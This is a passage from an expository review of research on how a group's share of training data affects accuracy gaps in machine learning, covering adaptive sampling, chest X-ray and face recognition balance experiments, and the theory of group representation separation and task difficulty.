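A developer does not know σ, τ, p or q before collecting data. Rolf and colleagues tested whether they could estimate these values from a small pilot sample. They drew 2,500 Goodreads reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books, trained models on parts of this sample and fitted the curves. They then used the curves to choose an allocation for a new training set of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews, aiming to minimize the larger of the two groups' errors. They ran the procedure ten times.

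At every training set size, the recommended allocation gave a lower worst-group error on average than sampling the groups equally or in proportion to their shares of the population, without raising the overall error. However, both the results and the recommendations varied widely between runs. Depending on the pilot sample, the recommended share of history books ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new set of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for a set of 40,000, eight times the size of the pilot.

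The researchers tried every whole percentage and found that the best share for history books was between 1% and 7%, depending on the size of the set, even though history books accounted for 38% of the reviews in the population. Ratings of fantasy books were harder to predict, so the larger group was the worse served, and helping it meant collecting even more of its reviews. Always adding data from the smaller group would have raised the worst-group error.

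Developers of large models now use small trial runs in a similar way to decide how much data to take from each source. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), researchers used small runs to estimate the best proportions of four sources, then trained a vision model with a billion parameters (adjustable settings) on that mixture. It performed better than a model trained on equal amounts from each source. This result supports the forecasting method but does not show that it reduces disparity, because the sources were datasets, not groups of people, and the aim was a low average error.

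### Sampling from the worst-served group

Developers can also adjust the allocation during collection, without a forecast. In *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020) proposed repeatedly finding the group with the highest loss, drawing a record from that group and using it to update the model. They proved that, for linear models and others with similarly well-behaved losses, this brings the highest group loss close to the lowest value that any model of that type can achieve, given enough steps and enough records to measure each group's loss.

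They presented the rule as an alternative to levelling down, because it accepts a loss for one group only if this helps the worst-served group. On two small datasets, about drug use and crime rates, the worst-served group's error fell but the other groups' errors typically rose. In both tests, the researchers sampled repeatedly from records they already had and measured the error on those same records. The tests therefore show how emphasis in training can shift between groups, but not what newly collected data would achieve. On a larger dataset of 101,766 records of patients with diabetes, the method reduced the error for the two oldest age groups on patients not used in training.

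The rule depends on knowing which group is worst served, and this is hard to tell from a few records. Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, found in simulations that a method relying only on its current estimates often settled on the wrong allocation. Their method allows for uncertainty by sampling from the group whose error could plausibly be the highest, and it never leaves a group unsampled for long. It draws records in pairs, one for training and one for measuring error, so only half of the records it collects are used for training.

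Adaptive sampling was tested on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, with the task of classifying people as male or female. Accuracy was lowest for Asian people, who were underrepresented at only 14% of the photographs. Extra photographs of them helped, and adaptive sampling gave clearly higher worst-group accuracy than sampling groups equally or in the dataset's natural proportions.

On the Adult dataset, white men were the worst-served of four groups and made up 63% of the records. Every sampling method ended with an accuracy of about 80.5% for them, which is roughly the best that logistic regression can do for white men even when it trains on them alone. The adaptive method still kept collecting their records, although records from other groups would have been more useful.

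Shekhar and colleagues therefore added a term that favours groups whose accuracy is still improving. They tested this on artificial data with one group near its lowest possible error and another that could still improve. The new version was 4 percentage points more accurate on the second group and no better or worse on the first.

Collecting more data from the worst-served group can also be a poor use of money if records differ in price. *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a hypothetical model that detects deforestation in four countries from satellite images. The developer has a budget of 1,000, and labeling an image costs 2 in country 3 and 1 elsewhere. Images from country 2 are half as informative about their own country as images from the other countries are about theirs. Each image also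 helps a little with the other three countries.

Always sampling from the worst-served country gives all four a performance score of 18.8. The highest possible average is 21.4, but it requires taking every image from countries 1 and 4, which then score 25.5. Countries 2 and 3 score 17.3, because the model learns about them only from their neighbours' images. Cai and colleagues call the equal outcome suboptimal, but that judgement depends on weighting every country equally and placing no value on equality itself. Their method lets a developer choose other weights. If country 4 counts for one and a half times as much as each of the others, for instance because it has long been neglected, the best allocation raises its score to 30.0 and lowers country 1's to 20.0.

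## Experiments that change a group's share of training images

To fit their curves, Rolf and colleagues varied each group's share of a fixed number of training records. Other researchers have used the same design to test whether under-representation explains gaps between men and women, or between races, in medical imaging and face recognition.

Because the total stays fixed, each extra image of a woman replaces an image of a man, so any change in accuracy comes from the allocation and not from a bigger dataset. But the experiment cannot show what would happen if a developer added images of women and kept all the images of men. It also cannot show whether a share that does harm in a dataset of 10,000 images would do any harm in one of a million.

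Careful experimenters also hold other attributes constant. *A systematic study of race and sex bias* (2022) trained models to outline the heart on MRI scans, each using scans from 176 people. When the researchers varied the proportion of men from 0% to 100%, they kept half of the people Black and half white, so that race did not change along with sex.

If under-representation were the only cause of a disparity, the model would perform better on whichever group supplied most of the training images, and equally well on groups with equal shares. If it performs worse on one group at every share, that group must have some other disadvantage.

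### Chest X-rays of men and women

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained models to detect diseases on chest X-rays from two public datasets, NIH (112,120 images) and CheXpert (224,316 images). They tried three neural network designs, varied the share of women in the training images from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points, and repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data. They gave men and women the same number of cases of each disease, so class imbalance could not explain the results. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to an X-ray with the disease than to one without it.

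The model performed worse on each sex when it had trained only on images of the other. Even when the under-represented sex made up 25% of the training images, its average AUC was significantly lower than with balanced data. Balancing the data did not detectably reduce performance on the other sex. For example, a model trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well on men as one trained only on men, despite having half as many images of men. This fits Rolf and colleagues' account of diminishing returns.

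These comparisons are all within one sex, so they show that women do better with a model trained on enough women, but not that women then do as well as men. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, pointed out that some groups in the earlier study did poorly even with models trained only on them. They ran an experiment on the same two datasets, with one X-ray per patient, training sets with 0%, 50% or 100% women, and test sets that were half women.

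The share of women in the training images affected accuracy, strongly for some diseases. But in most cases, the sex with more training images did not consistently do better. On the NIH data, the models detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) more accurately in men at every share, even after training only on women. On CheXpert, the pattern reversed, with higher accuracy in women.

One proposed explanation for the accuracy gap between the sexes was that breast tissue leaves the lungs underexposed on an X-ray. Weng and colleagues tested this by cropping out the lower two-fifths of every image. Accuracy fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. The reversal between datasets is also hard to explain by anatomy, because anatomy should have put women at a disadvantage in both.

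They then trained pneumothorax models on equal numbers of men and women from one dataset and tested them on the other. A large gap appeared only when they tested on NIH images, whichever dataset they had trained on. For this disease at least, the disparity seems to come from the NIH test images or their labels, so changing the training mixture would probably not remove it.

### Repeated scans and wrong labels

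Larrazabal and colleagues counted images, not patients. The number of X-rays per patient ranges from 1 to 184 in the NIH dataset and from 1 to 89 in CheXpert. A quarter of the images may come from many more or far fewer than a quarter of the patients, and a few people with dozens of scans can strongly influence a model. A model also learns less about women in general from ten scans of one woman than from one scan each of ten women. The 25% result may therefore reflect a greater scarcity of women or men than their share of the images indicates.

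Wrong labels are another problem. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and such software can record "no change from previous" as "no finding", even when the previous scan showed disease. This error is especially likely for patients with many scans. If it is more common for one sex, it can create a gap in measured accuracy regardless of each sex's share of the training images.

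Weng and colleagues tried to avoid such errors by choosing, where possible, a scan with a disease label for each patient. Accuracy was considerably higher than when they chose scans at random, especially on the NIH data, and they took this as evidence that many "no finding" labels were wrong. But accuracy could also have risen because their rule counts a patient as healthy only if no scan has the disease label, and people who never had the disease may be easier to tell apart from those who did.

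The main result of Larrazabal and colleagues still stands despite these problems. A few heavily scanned patients are unlikely to have produced the same pattern in two datasets, and Weng and colleagues also found that representation matters. But the problems make it doubtful that 25% is a general danger level. Weng and colleagues had a cleaner sample but did not test a 25% share, so their results cannot settle the question.

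### COVID-19, Alzheimer's disease and outlines of organs

In one study of chest X-rays, the share of men among COVID-19 patients made almost no difference to accuracy. Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022) used images of 700 people with the disease and 700 images of people without it in *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*. They tested 11 mixtures, varying the share of men among the COVID-19 patients in steps of ten points. Average accuracy at telling COVID-19 patients from people with normal lungs stayed between 97.6% and 98.4%.

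This is weak evidence that sex is unimportant. The accuracy figures combine men and women, so a fall for one sex could cancel out a rise for the other. The comparison group also stayed half male, so when all the COVID-19 patients were women, every man in the training data was free of the disease, and a model could have learned to treat a male chest as a sign of health. The experiment therefore changed both each sex's share of the COVID-19 images and how sex related to the diagnosis. The COVID-19 images also came from one hospital group and the others from a separate dataset. A model could have reached a high accuracy partly by recognising where an image came from, in which case the sex balance would have had little effect on accuracy.

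The same researchers found a clearer effect of age. They trained each model on a single age band, and each did better on patients close to that age. But the bands differed greatly in size. The comparison with normal lungs included 2,992 images of people in their sixties and only 210 of people aged 80 or over, so scarcity may account for some of the poor results for the oldest patients.

Including equal numbers of women and men still left a large gap in the detection of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. For *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023) assembled 432 people, half of them women, with similar ages in both sexes. Their models found 83.8% of the women with Alzheimer's but only 71.1% of the men, an equal opportunity gap of almost 13 percentage points. The men's disease was not clearly milder on standard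 clinical tests. However, each test set had only about nine women and nine men with the disease, and the 50 training runs drew repeatedly on the same small pool of patients, so the size of the gap is less certain than the study's significance tests imply.

Data was scarce for both sexes in this study. When the researchers halved the training set while keeping it balanced, accuracy fell sharply. More scans would probably have helped both men and women, but the experiment does not show whether they would have helped men more.

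*Unsupervised bias discovery in medical image segmentation* (2023) studied segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ instead of diagnosing a disease. It compared models trained only on men's chest X-rays with models trained only on women's. Both kinds tended to outline the lungs and heart more accurately in women. The usual measure of accuracy, the Dice score, is the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, relative to their combined size. The same error lowers the score more in a smaller organ. If a model draws a sphere with a radius one millimetre too small, it scores 94.9% when the true radius is 30 mm and 94.3% when it is 27 mm. Women's hearts and lungs are smaller on average, so this effect would tend to lower the scores for women and cannot explain why they were higher.

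*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) found that balancing the difficulty of the training cases left the gap between age groups unchanged. Training an age-balanced model on automatically generated outlines, whose quality varied with age, made the gap 66% wider than in the baseline model.

A larger training set does not guarantee smaller gaps between groups. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022) examined a foundation model pretrained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays for use in many later tasks. Disease detectors built on it had wider disparities by sex and race than a conventional model trained on 76,205 images, and they were less accurate overall. The comparison does not isolate the effect of dataset size, because the two models were trained by different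 methods. The researchers also had no access to the foundation model's internal settings, so they could not adjust them to the new task.

### Gender balance in face recognition

A face recognition model converts each photograph into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. It can wrongly match two different people or fail to match two photographs of one person. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) quotes a common assumption that systems built on skewed data are "bound to produce biased models".

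In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020) found that face recognition was still less accurate for women after training on equal numbers of men and women, with equal numbers of photographs of each. In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) then trained 42 models by applying three training methods to seven selections of images from each of two datasets. They measured how often each model matched two photographs of the same person when it was set to wrongly match different people only once in 100,000 comparisons.

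Accuracy was higher for men than for women in 22 of 24 comparisons after training on the larger of two balanced selections. One of the two exceptions was a tie at 0.01% accuracy, where the model failed almost completely for both sexes.

Five of the seven selections had the same number of people and the same number of images but different shares of women. The table shows results for the most accurate combination of dataset and method on two test sets, MORPH (photographs of white people taken under controlled conditions) and IJB-B (celebrity images from the web).

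| Women's share of training data | MORPH: men and women | Gap | IJB-B: men and women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.5% and 94.9% | 4.6 points | 38.8% and 20.4% | 18.4 points |
| 25% | 99.2% and 96.5% | 2.7 points | 43.4% and 23.0% | 20.4 points |
| 50% | 99.2% and 97.5% | 1.8 points | 51.7% and 27.2% | 24.6 points |
| 75% | 98.6% and 97.6% | 1.0 points | 38.2% and 24.2% | 14.0 points |
| 100% | 90.9% and 97.7% | 6.8 points, in women's favour | 35.4% and 19.4% | 15.9 points |

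The gap was smallest at 75% women on both test sets, and on the other two that the researchers used. (The paper's abstract states that a mostly male training set minimises the gap, but its tables and conclusion contradict this.)

Much of the reduction in the gap came from lower accuracy. On MORPH, increasing women's share of the training images from 50% to 75% raised women's accuracy by about 0.1 points and lowered men's by about 0.7. On IJB-B, the gap shrank by more than ten points, but accuracy fell for both sexes. A developer who chose the mixture with the smallest gap would have given women a less accurate system than one trained on equal shares.

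Including images of the other sex in the training set improved accuracy for women more often than for men. Across all the datasets and methods, accuracy for men was highest with an all-male training set in 20 of 24 cases, while accuracy for women was highest with an all-female training set in only 6.

Albiero and colleagues also compared each full dataset with a balanced version, made by discarding images of men and keeping the number of images labelled as women the same. With the most accurate combination, discarding about 1.85 million images of men lowered women's accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MORPH and from 25.7% to 22.3% on IJB-B. With another method, softmax, discarding men's images raised women's accuracy on every test. Balancing by deletion can therefore help or harm the smaller group, depending on how the model learns. Each of the 42 models came from a single training run, so the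 smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Race balance in face recognition

In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) varied the shares of four racial categories, which their source dataset labels African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They built 89 training sets, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person. They tested the models trained on these sets on 6,000 pairs of photographs from each category.

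When each group had an equal share of the training images, accuracy was 80.7% on Caucasian faces and 71.7% on African and Asian faces. A training set with 30% African faces and equal shares of the other three groups gave the same average accuracy, 74.8%. But the gap between the highest and lowest group accuracy fell from 9.0 points to 7.6, and the variance between the four accuracies fell from 13.5 to 8.2. The researchers concluded that some skewed datasets produce fairer results than a balanced one.

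Their tables give reason to doubt the size of this advantage. Of the 22 mixtures closest to equal shares, 21 had a lower variance than the balanced set. One of these had 30% Caucasian faces, though extra images of the best-served group should not make the results fairer. The balanced model may have been unusually uneven by chance. Tiny changes to the mixture also had large effects. Replacing 84 Indian people with 84 Caucasian people in one training set cut the variance from 12.2 to 9.3.

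The evidence from training on one category at a time is stronger because the researchers averaged five runs, whose results varied little. The table shows accuracy for their best method.

| Trained on | African faces | Asian faces | Caucasian faces | Indian faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5% | 75.0% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| Asian | 58.6% | 71.8% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| Caucasian | 71.5% | 76.4% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
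| Indian | 61.2% | 68.5% | 73.7% | 75.8% |

Models trained only on African or only on Caucasian faces did better on Asian faces than a model trained only on Asian faces. The quality or variety of the Asian training images might explain this result, but a shortage of Asian faces cannot. The researchers noted that Asian and Indian faces filled more of the frame in the training photographs than in the test ones.

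Gwilliam and colleagues enlarged the dataset in another experiment. They began with 2,500 people from each category and ten photographs of each person. They then added 12,500 photographs to one category at a time, either five more of each existing person or ten each of 1,250 new people. In all but one comparison, extra photographs of existing people raised accuracy more than photographs of new people did. Adding photographs of Caucasian people improved accuracy almost equally for African and Caucasian faces, even though it reduced the African share of the training set.

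### Imbalance in the gallery

The experiments on gender and race balance tested verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Police searching for a suspect instead use identification, which compares one photograph with a gallery of many known people. An imbalance in the gallery can also change the error rates.

In *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022) studied both kinds of imbalance with photographs of celebrities. Each training set in their main experiment had 70,000 images of 3,967 people, and they varied the share of men from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They tested the models on a gallery with equal numbers of men and women.

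Accuracy for either sex fell most when that sex was almost absent from training. Once a group made up about 10% of the people, adding more of them improved accuracy less. With equal numbers of men and women, the models still identified men more accurately, and the gap closed only when about 90% of the people in training were women. With equal numbers of men and women but different numbers of photographs per person, accuracy for the two sexes was closest when about 20% of the photographs showed men. A face dataset can therefore be balanced in at least two ways, by people or by photographs, and neither produced equal accuracy.

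By contrast, increasing women's share of the people in the gallery lowered accuracy for women, and the same was true for men. Models rarely match a photograph of a woman to one of a man, so each additional woman in the gallery is one more possible false match for a photograph of another woman. But adding more photographs of each person helped, because it gave the system more chances to find a correct match.

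Developers often split one dataset at random into training and test images, so both have the same imbalance. A model trained on few women identifies them less accurately, but their measured accuracy rises if the gallery also has few women, because there are fewer to confuse them with. The two effects can partly or entirely cancel out, so an audit may miss a disparity that appears when the model is used on a gallery with more women.

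Cherepanova and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights. These too identified men more accurately than women on a balanced gallery. Imbalanced training data cannot have caused that gap, so the test photographs or the design of the networks must have contributed.

### Whether equal numbers amount to balance

One response to these findings is that the "balanced" datasets were not balanced. In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) argued that people with the same ethnicity label do not all contribute equally to a model's ability to recognise that group. They used a classifier to score how strongly each face resembled its labelled group, and the average scores differed between groups with equal numbers of people. They then removed up to half of the people from the training set, starting with low-scoring people in the group with the lowest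 average.

Models trained on the remaining faces had smaller disparities than models trained on sets of the same size with equal numbers from each group. Some were at least as accurate as models trained on the full dataset. However, some of the low-scoring faces were probably mislabelled, so part of the benefit may have come from removing labelling errors. The method also relies on a classifier to score how typical a person looks of an ethnic group, and such scores are open to dispute.

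In *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (August 2026), Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues again reported that balancing alone did not produce the fairest system and could reduce overall accuracy. Their explanation is that a system with a strict threshold makes its false matches on the rare pairs of strangers who look very alike, whereas balancing mainly improves the model's scores for typical pairs. They changed the training method to make the model distinguish more sharply between similar-looking people from the same group, and this reduced disparities more than balancing the data did.

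They also criticised many studies for measuring fairness with the best threshold for each group separately, which makes the groups' accuracies look more alike than they would in practice. An automated border gate normally applies one threshold to everyone, and it may then mistakenly match strangers from one group far more often than strangers from another.

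## Why a group's share matters in some tasks and not in others

In the face and X-ray experiments, cutting a group's share of the training images sometimes sharply lowered accuracy for that group and sometimes made almost no difference. In *Representation Invariance and Allocation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for a measurement that would let developers predict which will happen.

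### The same test on 19 attributes

Most earlier experiments varied one or two attributes, such as sex. Alloula and colleagues varied 19 attributes across three tasks: finding fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, and detecting toxic online comments. Each attribute split the data into two groups, such as women and men, or frontal and side-view X-rays.

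For each task they trained a model on a random sample, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on new examples. For each attribute they built eleven fine-tuning sets of equal size, with one group's share rising from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, and repeated the fine-tuning nine times. They then fitted a straight line to each group's balanced accuracy as its share grew. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of real negatives that the model gets right. They also tried Rolf and colleagues' formula, but the fitted values were unstable, probably because some groups did not improve at all.

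A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, and fine-tuning can adjust all of them or only the last. The table shows the slope of the line, in percentage points, for some of the attributes. A slope of 5 means that a group's accuracy rises by about 5 points as its share rises from 0% to 100%.

| Task | Groups | Only the last layer adjusted | All layers adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Source of the image | 2.0 | 12.9 |
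| Skin lesions | Location on the body | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Skin lesions | Men and women | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Skin lesions | Two random groups | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Toxic comments | Whether they mention sexual orientation | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Frontal and side views | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable and fixed scanners | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Chest X-rays | Men and women | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays | White and non-white patients | −0.2 | −0.3 |

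The share of each sex in the data mattered for skin lesions but hardly at all for chest X-rays, so the effect of a group's share depends on the task as well as the attribute. For skin lesions, a slope of about one point can arise by chance, as the random groups show.

Few developers can raise a group's share from 0% to 100%. Raising it from 10% to 50% would add about 5 points at the steepest slope in the table. The real gain is probably smaller, because the models' loss changed about twice as fast near 0% and 100% as over the whole range.

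### Three common predictors

Alloula and colleagues checked whether a group's share of the training data mattered more when the group was rare in the initial data, when the initial model performed poorly on it, or when its classes were strongly imbalanced. None of these factors consistently predicted how much share mattered. Some groups that made up less than a fifth of the initial data gained nothing from a larger share.

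"Consistently" is an important qualification. In the comment data, the slope of a group's loss had a correlation of 0.93 with the group's initial accuracy and −0.95 with its class imbalance. In the X-ray data, the correlation with initial accuracy was moderate (0.52). In both datasets, groups that started with lower accuracy tended to gain more from a larger share, as developers usually assume. Only the skin data showed no sign of this, but it had only ten groups, too few to detect anything but a strong correlation.

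### How differently the model represents the groups

A network's last layer makes its prediction using only a list of numbers, called a representation, that the earlier layers compute from the input. Alloula and colleagues proposed that a group's share matters when the model represents the groups differently for the same label. If men and women with fluid around the lungs instead produce the same mixture of representations, the last layer can learn about women from men's X-rays.

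The researchers measured the difference by total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the representations fall into separate bins, with probabilities p(b) in one group and q(b) in the other, the distance is

½ Σ |p(b) − q(b)|.

Suppose the representations of X-rays showing fluid fall into three bins, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for women and 40%, 30% and 30% for men. The distance is half the sum of the differences between these probabilities, (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

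Now take two models fine-tuned on different allocations, with overall balanced accuracies A′ and A″, and accuracies A′(g) and A″(g) on group g. Alloula and colleagues proved that if the distance between the groups is at most ε for each label, then

|A′(g) − A″(g)| ≤ 2ε + |A′ − A″|.

In the proof, the last layer in effect draws a boundary around the representations it classes as positive. The proportion of the group's real positives inside that boundary can differ from the proportion of all real positives inside it by at most ε, and the same goes for negatives outside it. Each model's accuracy on the group is therefore within ε of its overall accuracy, so two models' accuracies on the group can differ by at most 2ε plus any difference in their overall accuracy.

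The theorem assumes that fine-tuning leaves the representations unchanged and that both models are tested on the same data. It also assumes that the fine-tuning sets differ only in the groups' shares, with the same proportion of positives overall and within each group. The experiments did not always meet this last condition. Fluid appeared on 35% of X-rays from portable scanners and 11% of those from fixed ones, so changing the mix of scanners also changed how common fluid was in the training data. This cannot explain every result, because share still mattered for the two groups of body locations, where malignant lesions were almost equally common (16% and 17%).

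By the same reasoning, if the distance is at most ε, the two groups' balanced accuracies can differ by at most ε under any one model. So when the theorem guarantees that share hardly matters, there is little disparity to remove. A large gap that persists at every allocation, like the one Weng and colleagues found for collapsed lungs, can occur only if the model represents the groups differently. Separation between groups is therefore necessary for share to have a large effect, but it does not guarantee one.

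### Colours and digits

Alloula and colleagues illustrated the idea with a standard set of handwritten digits, each coloured red or green. The model had to classify each digit as even or odd. They split the images in two ways, by colour and by whether the digit was below 5.

Colour is irrelevant to whether a digit is even, and the model's representations of red and green digits were almost as similar as those of two random groups. Changing the share of red digits had little effect on accuracy for either colour. A model fine-tuned only on green digits could still classify red ones.

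The shape of the digit, by contrast, is essential. Learning that 0, 2 and 4 are even does not help a model recognise a 6 or an 8. The distance between low and high digits was 0.17, about twice the distance between colours, and accuracy on either group dropped sharply as its share fell towards zero.

None of the three common predictors could have distinguished these cases. Whether split by colour or by size, the two groups were equally common in the initial training, had equal initial accuracy and contained equal numbers of even and odd digits.

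### Evidence from the real datasets

On all three real datasets, a group's share of the data mattered more when the groups were further apart. This correlation also held when the researchers adjusted all the layers and when they trained models from scratch. Differences in how an image was made, such as the view in an X-ray, usually separated the groups more than demographic differences did.

The initial models had already learned from both groups, so a share of 0% in fine-tuning did not mean that the model had never seen the group. When models were trained from scratch, the slopes of the loss were about ten times as steep as when only the last layer was adjusted. The flat lines for chest X-rays therefore do not show that a developer could have left women out from the start.

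The theorem's limits are also very loose. For most groups in the digit, X-ray and comment data, it allowed accuracy to change by up to 25 points, while the largest slope in the table for the last layer alone is 2. For skin lesions it allowed more than 50 points, because even random groups had a distance above 0.25. The test set had only 175 malignant lesions, and estimates of this distance are too high when there are few examples, which can make a rare group look more separated than it is.

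The calculation also has an error in the other direction. The researchers measured the distance for one dimension of the representation at a time and averaged the results. The theorem requires the distance between the complete distributions, which is at least as large as this average and can be much larger. The calculated limits are therefore not guaranteed to hold.

To test whether separation between groups causes the sensitivity to a group's share, Alloula and colleagues reduced that separation. During the initial training on chest X-rays, they penalised the model for differences between the groups' average representations within each label. Across five attributes, the average distance fell from 0.995 to 0.87, and the average slope fell from 1 point to zero. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%.

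The result fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it. At a distance of 0.87, the groups were still almost completely separate, and the theorem would allow any change in accuracy. The penalty might instead have removed information about the disease, leaving the last layer less to learn from anyone's X-rays.

The most practical test used CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, two radiology foundation models each trained on more than a million images. The researchers trained a single new layer on each model's representations of 16,000 chest X-rays. In both models, imaging differences separated the groups most, followed by age, gender and ethnicity, so, under the hypothesis, balancing by imaging should matter most.

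Training on equal numbers of frontal and side views, or of portable and fixed scanners, raised average group accuracy by more than 2 points with CheXagent and more than 3 with RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2. Balancing by gender or race had little effect. The correlations between separation and sensitivity ranged from 0.60 to 0.95. The gains were measured against training sets that contained only one of the two groups, so a hospital that already had 20% side views would probably gain less by going to 50%.

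The groups were also coarse. A model that is insensitive to the share of white patients might still be sensitive to the share of a particular ethnic group within the "non-white" category. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) had already suggested that how developers define groups helps to explain why methods of reducing disparity often fail.

The totals were fixed here too, but one result suggests that absolute numbers may matter. A group's share had slightly more effect when the fine-tuning sets of chest X-rays were smaller.

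### When one group is harder to predict

Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, investigated a different explanation, that some groups are harder for models to learn than others. They trained a separate model for each group, using equal numbers of examples, and measured the gap in accuracy between these models. Then they trained one model on both groups and measured the gap between its accuracy on each. The amplification factor is the second gap divided by the first. For example, if the separate models score 95% and 85% and the shared model scores 94% and 80%, the gap grows from 10 points to 14, so the factor is 1.4.

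The first test of this used photographs of objects and animals, with pairs of categories as artificial groups. In the easy group the model had to tell flowers from aquatic mammals, and in the hard group it had to tell medium-sized mammals from carnivores. Across 30 such tasks, a widely used network called ResNet-18 had a factor of 1.19 ± 0.12. LeNet, a much simpler network, had a factor of 0.84, but this does not make it a better choice. The simpler networks were inaccurate overall, perhaps because they could not learn even the easy groups well.

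The hard pairs also differed from network to network. Difficulty therefore depends on the model as well as the data, so a developer cannot reliably find the harder group by inspecting the dataset.

Bell and Sagun then trained ResNet-18 to estimate people's ages from the face photographs in FairFace. They gave every racial category the same number of faces and the same mix of ages. Accuracy was still lowest for faces that annotators had labelled Black, and in all but one comparison the gap was wider than separate models for each category would have produced. For faces labelled white, sharing a model made the gaps smaller than expected.

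Bell and Sagun had discarded some photographs of Black people to balance the dataset. When they put these back, giving that group about 1.6 times as many faces as each of the others, the gap between it and every other group narrowed. Doubling the weight of the existing photographs of Black people narrowed the gaps less. This experiment is unusual in adding one group's data without removing anyone else's, and it suggests that more data can help a group that is not under-represented. But Bell and Sagun called the results preliminary, and they reported them as gaps, so part of the change could be due to the model doing worse on the other groups.

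*Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) similarly found that some categories of photographs remained harder to classify than others when each had the same number of examples. It reports that adding examples then helps only if they contain new information, which fits the larger benefit from new faces in Bell and Sagun's test.

### When sharing a model helps the harder group

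Sharing a model between groups can widen or narrow the gap between them. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) derived formulas for simplified models and showed that a shared model can widen the gap even when the groups are of equal size. The effect can be especially large when the number of features is close to the number of training records. Sharing narrowed the gap when they flipped the labels of 5% of red digits and 25% of green digits in the training data. Separate models had a large gap between the colours, but a shared model had a small one, because it also learned how to classify green digits from the cleaner labels on red ones. The same kind of transfer made colour shares unimportant for Alloula and colleagues.

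The length of training matters too. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) showed that when groups differ in size, a model can go through a stage in which it learns little except the majority's patterns. They calculated a minimum amount of further training needed to get past this stage. A model may therefore do badly on a minority because the developer stopped training too early, in which case longer training could help without new data.

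### How much more data a harder group needs

Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, studied how the best mix of men and women in the training data changes when the task is harder for one group. They simulated healthy and sick men and women, and made the task harder for women by randomly flipping some of their training labels. With no flipped labels, equal shares worked best. The more labels they flipped, the larger the share of women in the best training set. The mix that produced the smallest gap between men and women also gave the highest overall accuracy.

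A rough calculation shows why the harder group needs more examples. If a fraction r of the labels is flipped at random, the average difference between the labels of sick and healthy people shrinks to 1 − 2r times its original size. Detecting this smaller difference just as reliably takes about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many examples, which is four times as many when a quarter of the labels are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are.

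In one test, models learned to identify blond hair in photographs of celebrities. They were less accurate for men when trained on equal numbers of men and women. Training on 80% men cut the gap by 3.4 points and slightly raised overall accuracy. For chest X-rays, the best mixture was 60% women, but the gap was already small with equal shares, so the improvement could be due to chance. In both cases, the researchers chose the best mixture after seeing the results of many, which tends to exaggerate its benefit.

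Averaging the predictions of several models trained on the same examples can narrow gaps without extra data. In a hair-colour task, averaging 20 models raised accuracy by 1.5 points for men and 0.7 for women, which suggests that part of the remaining gap was due to variance.

The weak point of this explanation is its measure of difficulty. On the real datasets, Claucich and colleagues defined the harder group as the one with lower accuracy after balanced training, so difficulty there means only the accuracy gap that remains after balancing. They acknowledged that the gap could have other causes, such as one group's examples being less varied, and suggested measuring difficulty by how often human experts disagree or make mistakes on each case.

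Difficulty and separation are compatible explanations. A model can have very different balanced accuracy on two groups only if it represents them differently, so a group that is much harder than another must also be separate from it. But separate groups can be equally easy, as the low and high digits were.

A developer who knows that a group is harder to predict also needs to know why before deciding whether to collect more of its data. In the simulation, the label errors were random, so a larger sample could average them out. More data would not help in this way if the difficulty came from uninformative features or from labels that are wrong in a consistent direction.

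## Wrong labels and missing information in records about people

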